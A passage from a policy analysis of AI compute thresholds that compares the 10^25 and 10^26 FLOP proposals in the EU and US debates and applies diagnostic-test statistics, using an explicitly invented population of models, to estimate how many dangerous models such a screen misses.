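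The calculation also assumes that the evaluations are accurate. If evaluators miss half of the hazardous models in each band, they find 14 in the upper band and 5 in the lower one, and relative sensitivity is still 74%. But models just above the threshold may barely have the capability, so evaluators could miss a larger share of them. If they find all 28 hazardous models in the upper band but only 5 of the 10 in the lower one, relative sensitivity appears to be 85%, which makes raising the threshold look less harmful than it is.

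Another assumption is that future models will resemble those already tested. If efficiency gains make 20 of next year's 30 lower-band models hazardous, relative sensitivity drops to 28/48, or 58%. Developers may also train more models in that band once that no longer brings extra duties. Even if nothing changes, 38 hazardous models are a small sample, and treating them as a random sample of future ones gives a 95% confidence interval for relative sensitivity of about 57% to 87%.

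### What a lower threshold would catch

Suppose instead that the regulator considers lowering the threshold to flag 50 more models. Evaluations of the 60 models already flagged don't rule out any number of hazardous models among the 50, from none to all.

The share of models that are hazardous falls from 93% in the upper band to 33% in the lower band, but this trend may not continue below the threshold. Distilled and compute-efficient models may be much more common there, and their risk need not follow the trend for large general models. Extending the trend to guess that the next band down contains almost no hazardous models could be reasonable if all three bands held the same kinds of model.

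If the 50 models include 12 of the 32 hazardous ones that the screen misses, lowering the threshold would raise sensitivity from 54% to 71% and add 38 false alarms. Finding each additional hazardous model would take about four evaluations, compared with three in the band just above the current threshold. A regulator who relied on the trend would therefore reject a change nearly as worthwhile as continuing to evaluate models in that band.

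People who want to raise a threshold can use evidence from flagged models to measure both the evaluations they would save and the detections they would lose. Those who want to lower it can count the extra evaluations, but nobody knows what those evaluations would find. The case for lowering the threshold may therefore look weaker only because nobody has tested the models that would be added.

Raising the threshold also makes a later reversal harder to justify. Once models in the lower band no longer have to be evaluated, the regulator has only the old result for those models, in which 10 of 30 were hazardous. If the true number rises to 20, routine evaluations won't show it. But 93% of the models above the new threshold would be hazardous, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the revision had worked.

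### The dispute over 10^25

The European and American disputes of 2026 both concern models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. In Europe, the main proposal is to stop flagging these models automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. Bertuzzi reports that by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

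If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year, they have grown 64-fold in the three years since negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold. Raising it to 10^26 would offset only part of that growth, and at the same rate the largest runs would grow another tenfold in about 20 months.

In the United States, by contrast, the proposal in dispute would lower the threshold. The state laws use 10^26, and a House discussion draft from June 2026 largely follows their definition of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. When it endorsed California's law, Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed 10^25 instead.

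The framework's second condition is that the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) gives the draft's compute threshold as 10^25. It also quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, who asked whether that figure was still the frontier. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that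 the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Most other criticism of the draft concerned different provisions. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes a fuller response from the company's head of federal affairs, who addressed four criticisms, none of them about the compute threshold. The "risk thresholds" he discussed are the amounts of harm that would allow the government to block a model, which are more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

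In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal legislation, which Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that David Sacks responded the same day that the proposed threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He argued that the rules could reach developers of less capable systems, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily.

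### Which arguments the evidence can test

The table sorts the main arguments by what evaluations of models above 10^25 could contribute. Some of these arguments are implied by a proposal but not stated by its supporters.

| Argument | Side | What evaluations of models above 10^25 can show |
|---|---|---|
| Many models above 10^25 are not dangerous | Sacks, by implication | Whether this is true |
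| A threshold of 10^26 would lose few detections | Supporters of a higher EU threshold, by implication | Whether this is true |
| A threshold of 10^26 may miss some powerful models | Anthropic | Only the misses between 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Dangerous models may come to need less compute | Anthropic | Nothing about models that need less than 10^25 |
| Compliance costs fall hardest on small developers | Sacks | Nothing, since this is about cost |
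| Rules can be designed to burden frontier companies most | Amodei | Nothing, since this is about cost |

Flagged models can inform the choice between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26. The EU already requires providers to evaluate models in that band, so their results could be used to calculate the relative sensitivity of a 10^26 threshold. American legislators could use the same results, even though their own states don't flag these models, but they would have to allow for differences between providers' tests and for models that aren't offered in Europe. There appears to be no public count of how many models in the band have a particular dangerous capability, so neither side has yet supported its preferred threshold with this evidence.

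Sacks's figure for leading models is plausible. If compute grows fourfold each year, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, implies about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for November 2026. But the implications of a model's distance from the frontier depend on the target condition. Under the EU's relative standard, a model that used a hundredth of the leading models' compute is unlikely to match their capabilities, so flagging it is probably a false alarm. This is a good argument for raising the EU threshold.

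The argument is much weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which names the risks it is meant to address: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. Whether a model has a named capability doesn't depend on how far the frontier has moved. Sacks complained in September about using evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Those competitors' models may still need testing, because being behind the frontier doesn't show that a model lacks the capability.

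His warning about startups depends heavily on the second condition. By Clark's figures, a 10^25 run would cost about $5 million, which many startups could afford, but the framework's limit on research spending is 200 times as high. If the bill keeps both financial limits, it would cover "most of Silicon Valley" only if most companies there reached one of them. More companies will presumably do so as the industry grows, but that problem is separate from a low compute threshold.

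Evaluations of flagged models can also be used to assess an exemption for small developers, in the same way as a higher threshold. Suppose small developers made 12 of the 60 flagged models in the invented population, and four of those 12 are hazardous. Exempting small developers would avoid 12 evaluations but reduce detections from 38 to 34, for a relative sensitivity of 34/38, or 89%.

The claim that dangerous capabilities may come to require less compute is harder to test. Anthropic suggests that governments might eventually have to replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities. But an annual review that relies on evaluations of models above 10^25 could leave the threshold unchanged for years after dangerous models appeared below it.

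The framework would produce some evidence about smaller models. Every six months, a covered developer would publish a risk report on all the models it offers to outside users, including those below 10^25. The report would summarise what the developer knows about their dangerous capabilities, which might be little for a small model it never tested thoroughly. Companies that the rules don't cover, including some that make distilled or specialised models, would not publish these reports.

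Discovering such a model might not be enough to change the law either. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that under the draft bill, only Congress could strengthen the rules. If that also applies to the compute threshold, the agency would need new legislation to lower it, even though the framework recommends an annual review.

The cost arguments need different evidence, such as compliance costs for companies of different sizes. Sacks may be right that a fixed cost hurts a small company more, even if every model it makes is dangerous. Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The framework's financial limits are consistent with that aim, but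 they don't show that 10^25 is the right threshold for detecting dangerous models. A legislature could reasonably accept a screen that misses more dangerous models to spare small companies the expense, but the savings would not be evidence that the exempted models are harmless.

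## How a compute screen's accuracy could be measured

To learn how many dangerous models a compute threshold misses, a regulator needs evidence about models below it. Medical statisticians and epidemiologists have several ways to get such evidence about tests. Nobody appears to have tried any of them on a compute threshold, so the applications below are inferences. They assume accurate evaluations and use the invented population of 1,000 models, in which the screen flags 38 of the 70 hazardous ones. The correct sensitivity is therefore 54%, and each method's estimate can be compared with that figure.

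### Testing unflagged models at random

Suppose evaluators test all 60 flagged models and 47 of the 940 unflagged ones, chosen at random. Each unflagged model has a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each hazardous one they find counts as 20 hazardous unflagged models.

| Hazardous models found in 47 tests | Estimated number missed | Estimated sensitivity | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 19% |
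| 1 | 20 | 66% | 33% |
| 2 | 40 | 49% | 27% |
| 3 | 60 | 39% | 14% |
| 4 or more | 80 or more | 32% or less | 7% |

About one such audit in five would find no hazardous models, and the regulator might mistake that result for proof that the threshold catches them all. If a share p of the unflagged models is hazardous, the chance that n random tests all find no hazard is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, which is the highest share that is still plausible after such a result. For 47 tests it is 6.4%, or about 60 of the 940 unflagged models, so the sensitivity could still be as low as 39%.

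Larger audits give better estimates, but the improvement is slow.

| Unflagged models tested | Middle 95% of sensitivity estimates |
|---|---|
| 47 | 32% to 100% |
| 94 | 35% to 100% |
| 235 | 42% to 70% |
| 470 | 48% to 63% |

Cronin and Vickers point out that a random sample must be large enough to include an adequate number of missed cases, which is hard to plan. In the heart-scan study they discuss, doctors verified only 97 of 6,745 patients with negative results but found 32 missed cases, presumably because they chose patients who seemed likely to be ill. Evaluators who sampled the invented population at random would have to test nearly all 940 unflagged models to find 32 hazardous ones.

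### Testing some kinds of model more heavily

Evaluators can give models different chances of selection, as long as they know each model's chance. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes inverse probability weighting, which weights each verified case by one divided by its chance of verification.

A regulator could use this method to test a set number of unflagged models in each class.

| Class | Unflagged models | Tested | Each counts as | Hazardous models found | Estimated number missed | True number missed |
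|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large general models | 46 | 23 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B: distilled or compute-efficient models | 494 | 38 | 13 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| C: specialised scientific models | 400 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 940 | 101 | | 4 | 27 | 32 |

The estimated sensitivity is 38/65, or 58%. Finding one more hazardous model in class B would lower it to 49%. Finding none there would raise it to 73%, and this would happen in nearly a quarter of such audits.

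This plan estimates the total number of missed models slightly less precisely than 101 tests chosen at random would. Its standard error, a measure of the typical error, is about 17 models, compared with 16. This is because evaluators use 23 tests on class A, which has only four of the missed models, so each missed model found in class B has a large weight in the estimate. But the regulator also gets a separate, rough estimate for each class and can use these to recalculate the sensitivity when the mix of models changes, which is the standard remedy for spectrum bias.

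Grouping models by something that predicts danger works better. Suppose a cheap automated benchmark gives high scores to 100 unflagged models, including 24 of the 32 missed models. Testing 50 of those 100 and 42 of the other 840 estimates the number of missed models with a standard error of about 13, compared with 17 if the 92 models were chosen at random from all 940. Evaluators still have to test some low scorers, because a specialised model with a dangerous capability may score low on the benchmark.

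### Comparing the screen with a second source

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases their records miss. With two sources, A and B, the estimated total is

N = N(A) × N(B) / N(AB),

where N(AB) is the number of cases in both. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies this formula to two sets of death records.

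For a compute screen, the second source could be a government institute or a network of outside researchers. Suppose it finds 20 hazardous models, and 16 of them are among the 38 that the screen flagged. The estimated total is 38 × 20 / 16 = 47.5, far below the true 70. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version of the formula for small samples. That version gives 47.2 here, so the small sample isn't the main reason the estimate is too low.

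Dividing 38 by the estimated total gives a sensitivity of 16/20, or 80%. The 38 cancels, so the estimate is right only if the second source's 20 models are typical of all hazardous models. That source found 42% of the hazardous models above the threshold (16 of 38) but only 13% of those below it (4 of 32), so its models aren't typical. Researchers tend to look at large, prominent models, which are also the ones a compute threshold flags.

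*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same bias in medical records. If cases in one source are more likely than others to appear in the second, the estimated total is too low. Checking whether two sources are linked in this way requires at least a third source. A third source would help less if it also concentrated on prominent models, because all three could then miss the same models.

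Sources can also refer cases to each other. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that such referrals can seriously bias the usual statistical models, even those that allow for some dependence between sources. Suppose an institute independently finds 20 hazardous models, 11 of them flagged, which gives a nearly correct sensitivity estimate of 55%. If the institute then adds ten more flagged models that it learned about from the regulator, 21 of its 30 models are flagged, and the estimate rises to 70%.

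*A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) adapts capture-recapture to two screening tests when only people who test positive have a known diagnosis. A regulator could pair the compute threshold with a threshold on benchmark scores and evaluate every model above either. This would reveal some of the hazardous models that the compute threshold misses. But the regulator couldn't estimate how many hazardous models are below both thresholds without knowing how strongly compute and benchmark scores are related among such models.

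Making the second source a random sample avoids this problem. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) reports general agreement that this kind of design is the only sure way to make the sources independent. Epidemiologists call the random sample an "anchor stream". *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) describes a community where people who think they are at high risk volunteer for testing. Researchers draw and test a small random sample of residents only after the voluntary testing closes, so that the sample can't affect who volunteers.

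An anchor stream, a random sample of the unflagged models, lets a regulator use results from prominent models without treating those models as typical. In the earlier example, evaluators tested 20 prominent unflagged models and found ten hazardous ones. Adding the 38 hazardous models that the screen flagged gives 48 known hazardous models. If evaluators also test a random 5% of the unflagged models and find one hazardous model that was not already known, it counts as 20, because each sampled model represents 20 unflagged models. The estimated total is then 48 + 20 = 68, and the estimated sensitivity is 38/68, or 56%. The standard correction, which treated the 20 prominent models as typical, gave 7%.

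The estimate still depends heavily on how many new hazardous models evaluators find. It would be 79% if they found none and 43% if they found two. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) reports that even a small anchor stream can give much more precise results than ordinary capture-recapture, but it can't make up for having almost no missed cases in the sample.

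### Waiting for incidents

A regulator could list every model released in a given year, whether or not the screen flagged it, and record which ones people later use to cause serious harm, much as doctors follow up patients. This doesn't require access to the models, but it takes years and measures harm rather than capability.

Pavlou and colleagues advise setting a minimum follow-up time for all patients. They describe a review of MRI scans for early multiple sclerosis, in which the studies' average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate the scans' sensitivity and underestimate their specificity.

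The same could happen with a compute threshold if incidents involving flagged models come to light faster. Suppose investigators trace an incident to 20% of the flagged hazardous models each year, but to only 5% of the unflagged ones. After one year, they have traced incidents to about 7.6 flagged models and 1.6 unflagged ones, so sensitivity appears to be 83%. This figure falls to 78% after five years and is still 65% after 20. The flagged hazardous models without an incident also look like false alarms, so specificity after one year appears to be 95% instead of 98%.

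If the yearly rates were equal for flagged and unflagged models, the estimate would be right on average after any length of time. But EU law makes them unequal by requiring only providers of flagged models to report serious incidents. Investigators would do better to collect incident reports from hospitals, police and cybersecurity teams, and only then find out which model was involved and how much compute was used to train it. Even then, flagged models may have more users, and so more incidents, than equally capable unflagged ones.

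### Calculating a range of possible answers

If evaluators can't choose models at random, they can calculate which values of sensitivity and specificity fit the data without assuming that the tested models are typical. Kosinski and Barnhart's *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003) calls the set of these values the "test ignorance region". To find it, a researcher tries every possible number of cases among the unchecked positives and the unchecked negatives.

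Alonzo illustrates the region with a study of heart scans in an emergency department, where only 78 of the 487 patients received the reference standard.

| Scan result | Disease found | No disease found | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 43 | 7 | 30 |
| Negative | 15 | 13 | 379 |

Estimated from the checked patients alone, sensitivity is 74% and specificity is 65%. With the Begg and Greenes correction, sensitivity is 24% and specificity is 94%. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, sensitivity could be from 10% to 83%.

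This wide range still rules out the uncorrected pair of figures, 74% sensitivity and 65% specificity. Sensitivity could be 74% only if nearly all the 379 unchecked patients with negative scans were healthy, and those correct negatives would raise specificity to at least 91%.

A regulator can narrow the range by making a weaker assumption about how evaluators choose models. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a method by Zhou that uses a ratio, k. For the unflagged models, k is how many times as likely evaluators are to test a hazardous model as a harmless one. If they test x hazardous and y harmless models, and m of the 940 are hazardous, then

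m / (940 − m) = x / (k × y).

The 20 prominent models included ten hazardous and ten harmless ones, so m = 940 / (k + 1).

| Assumed value of k | Estimated number missed | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 470 | 7% |
| 10 | 85 | 31% |
| 28 (about the true value) | 32 | 54% |
| 50 | 18 | 67% |

Nobody would know the true value of k in practice, but experts might agree that it is between 10 and 50, which would put the sensitivity between 31% and 67%. This is more informative than the logical range of 4% to 79%, and readers who disagree with the experts can use their own values of k.

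The same approach can show how much refusals weaken a random audit. Suppose evaluators choose 47 unflagged models at random, but the developers of seven refuse to cooperate, and two of the other 40 models prove hazardous. The screen's estimated sensitivity is 49% if all seven untested models are harmless and 17% if all seven are hazardous. This 32-point range is in addition to the ordinary sampling error.

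Bayesian methods combine the data with prior beliefs, such as experts' estimates. Arifin and Yusof describe one by Hajivandi and colleagues that works even if nobody has checked any negative results, as long as researchers can estimate the prevalence. In the invented population, the sensitivity would be 38 divided by the estimated number of hazardous models. Assuming a prevalence of 5% gives 76%, and assuming 10% gives 38%. The method makes clear how the estimate depends on the assumed prevalence, but it can't show whether that assumption is right.

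### Making a list of models

A random sample requires a complete list of the population, and Pavlou and colleagues note that such lists are rare even in medicine. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) gives a retirement community as a suitable example because it has a fixed and known number of members. New AI models appear all the time, so a regulator would first have to choose a date and list the models that existed then.

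For general-purpose models, much of the work may be manageable. The Stack reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above that level. Around the same time, Epoch counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 that might be. By subtraction, between about 150 and 290 known models are covered by the EU's general-purpose rules but fall below its main threshold. Testing 47 of them would cover between a sixth and a third.

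The list would be harder to extend to modified models. Most companies that modify a model don't become providers under the AI Act, so no official register would include their versions. Models that companies use only internally may not be on any public list either.

The regulator would also have to decide whether a modified version counts as a separate model. If one of the 32 missed models has 100 fine-tuned copies with the same dangerous capability, counting every copy lowers the threshold's sensitivity from 54% to 22%. It seems more sensible to count near-identical copies once, and to count a version separately if fine-tuning has given it a new capability. But evaluators may not know which versions have new capabilities until they test them, so they could first sample groups of related models and then test a few versions within each group.

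An incomplete list of models causes a bias that testing more of the listed models can't remove. Suppose the list leaves out 340 of the 940 unflagged models, including 20 of the 32 hazardous ones. Even if evaluators tested every model on the list, they would find only 12 hazardous models that the screen missed, and would calculate a sensitivity of 38/50, or 76%. That figure would be correct for the models on the list, but the sensitivity for the whole population would be 38/70, or about 54%.

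### Whether an audit defeats the purpose of the filter

Auditing a random sample of the models that a compute screen lets through would help measure the screen's accuracy, but it is an inefficient way to catch dangerous models. Evaluators would have to test about 29 unflagged models for each hazardous one they found, compared with about 1.6 flagged models.

However, evaluators can estimate how many models the filter misses without testing every unflagged one. An audit of 47 models leaves 95% of the unflagged ones untested. The government could pay for the tests, so that small developers would not face the costs the threshold is meant to spare them. But thorough testing of closed models may require access that only their developers can give, and many would probably refuse if the audit were purely voluntary.

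The objection is stronger if the regulator wants a precise estimate. Auditing 47 models adds 78% to the number of evaluations, since the 60 flagged models are evaluated anyway. Auditing 470 would usually estimate sensitivity to within about nine percentage points, but it would take nearly eight times as many evaluations as the flagged models do. The larger audit would be hard to justify if each evaluation involved retraining the model or running a laboratory trial.

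A small audit can still be worthwhile if a rough answer would change the regulator's decision. Suppose the regulator would keep the threshold if it caught at least 80% of hazardous models. If it caught 80%, evaluators would find two or more hazardous models among the 47 only about 8% of the time, compared with about half the time at the true sensitivity of 54%. Finding two or more would therefore be a good reason to investigate further, but finding fewer would provide little reassurance.

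Repeating the audit each year would add tests, but models change from year to year. Pooling five years of results would give a more precise estimate of average sensitivity but could hide a recent drop.

Evaluating a model carries different risks from those of an unnecessary biopsy. Retraining the model to find out how dangerous it could become may create a more dangerous version, which evaluators then have to keep secure.

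### What to publish with an accuracy figure

Medical researchers use the STARD checklist to report studies of diagnostic tests and the QUADAS-2 checklist to judge those studies' risk of bias. QUADAS-2 covers four areas: how researchers selected patients, how they used the test, how they used the reference standard, and what happened to each patient and when. A study of a compute screen could adapt these checklists by publishing the following information.

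| Area | Information to publish |
|---|---|
| Models | The list they came from, its date, known gaps and how it counts modified versions |
| Compute screen | The threshold, the operations counted, the error in the compute estimates, and whether anyone chose the threshold after seeing the results |
| Target condition and evaluation | The exact capability, the tools and computing budget allowed, the evaluation's known error rates, and whether evaluators knew each model's training compute |
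| Testing | The number of flagged and unflagged models tested, how evaluators chose them, how many developers refused, and how long after release the tests took place |
| Results | The counts behind each percentage, the confidence interval, any unclear results, and the range of answers if the untested models are not typical |

Pavlou and colleagues explain that researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the results can pick whichever value happens to work best in their data. That threshold will tend to do worse on new models, especially if the study was small.

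Unclear results matter because some models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, are too close to the threshold to classify with confidence. Pavlou and colleagues recommend reporting unclear results separately. They also recommend a cautious calculation that counts an unclear result as a miss if the person has the disease and as a false alarm otherwise. In a review of heart scans, this calculation gave an area under the curve of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for other methods. Under the STARD guidelines, researchers should explain how they handled missing and unclear results, but Stahlmann and colleagues report that only about a third of the diagnostic studies in one set of reviews adequately reported the unclear ones.

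If evaluators found two hazardous models in the random audit of 47, the regulator could report an estimated sensitivity of 49% for the named capability among the 1,000 listed models. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 20% to 90%.
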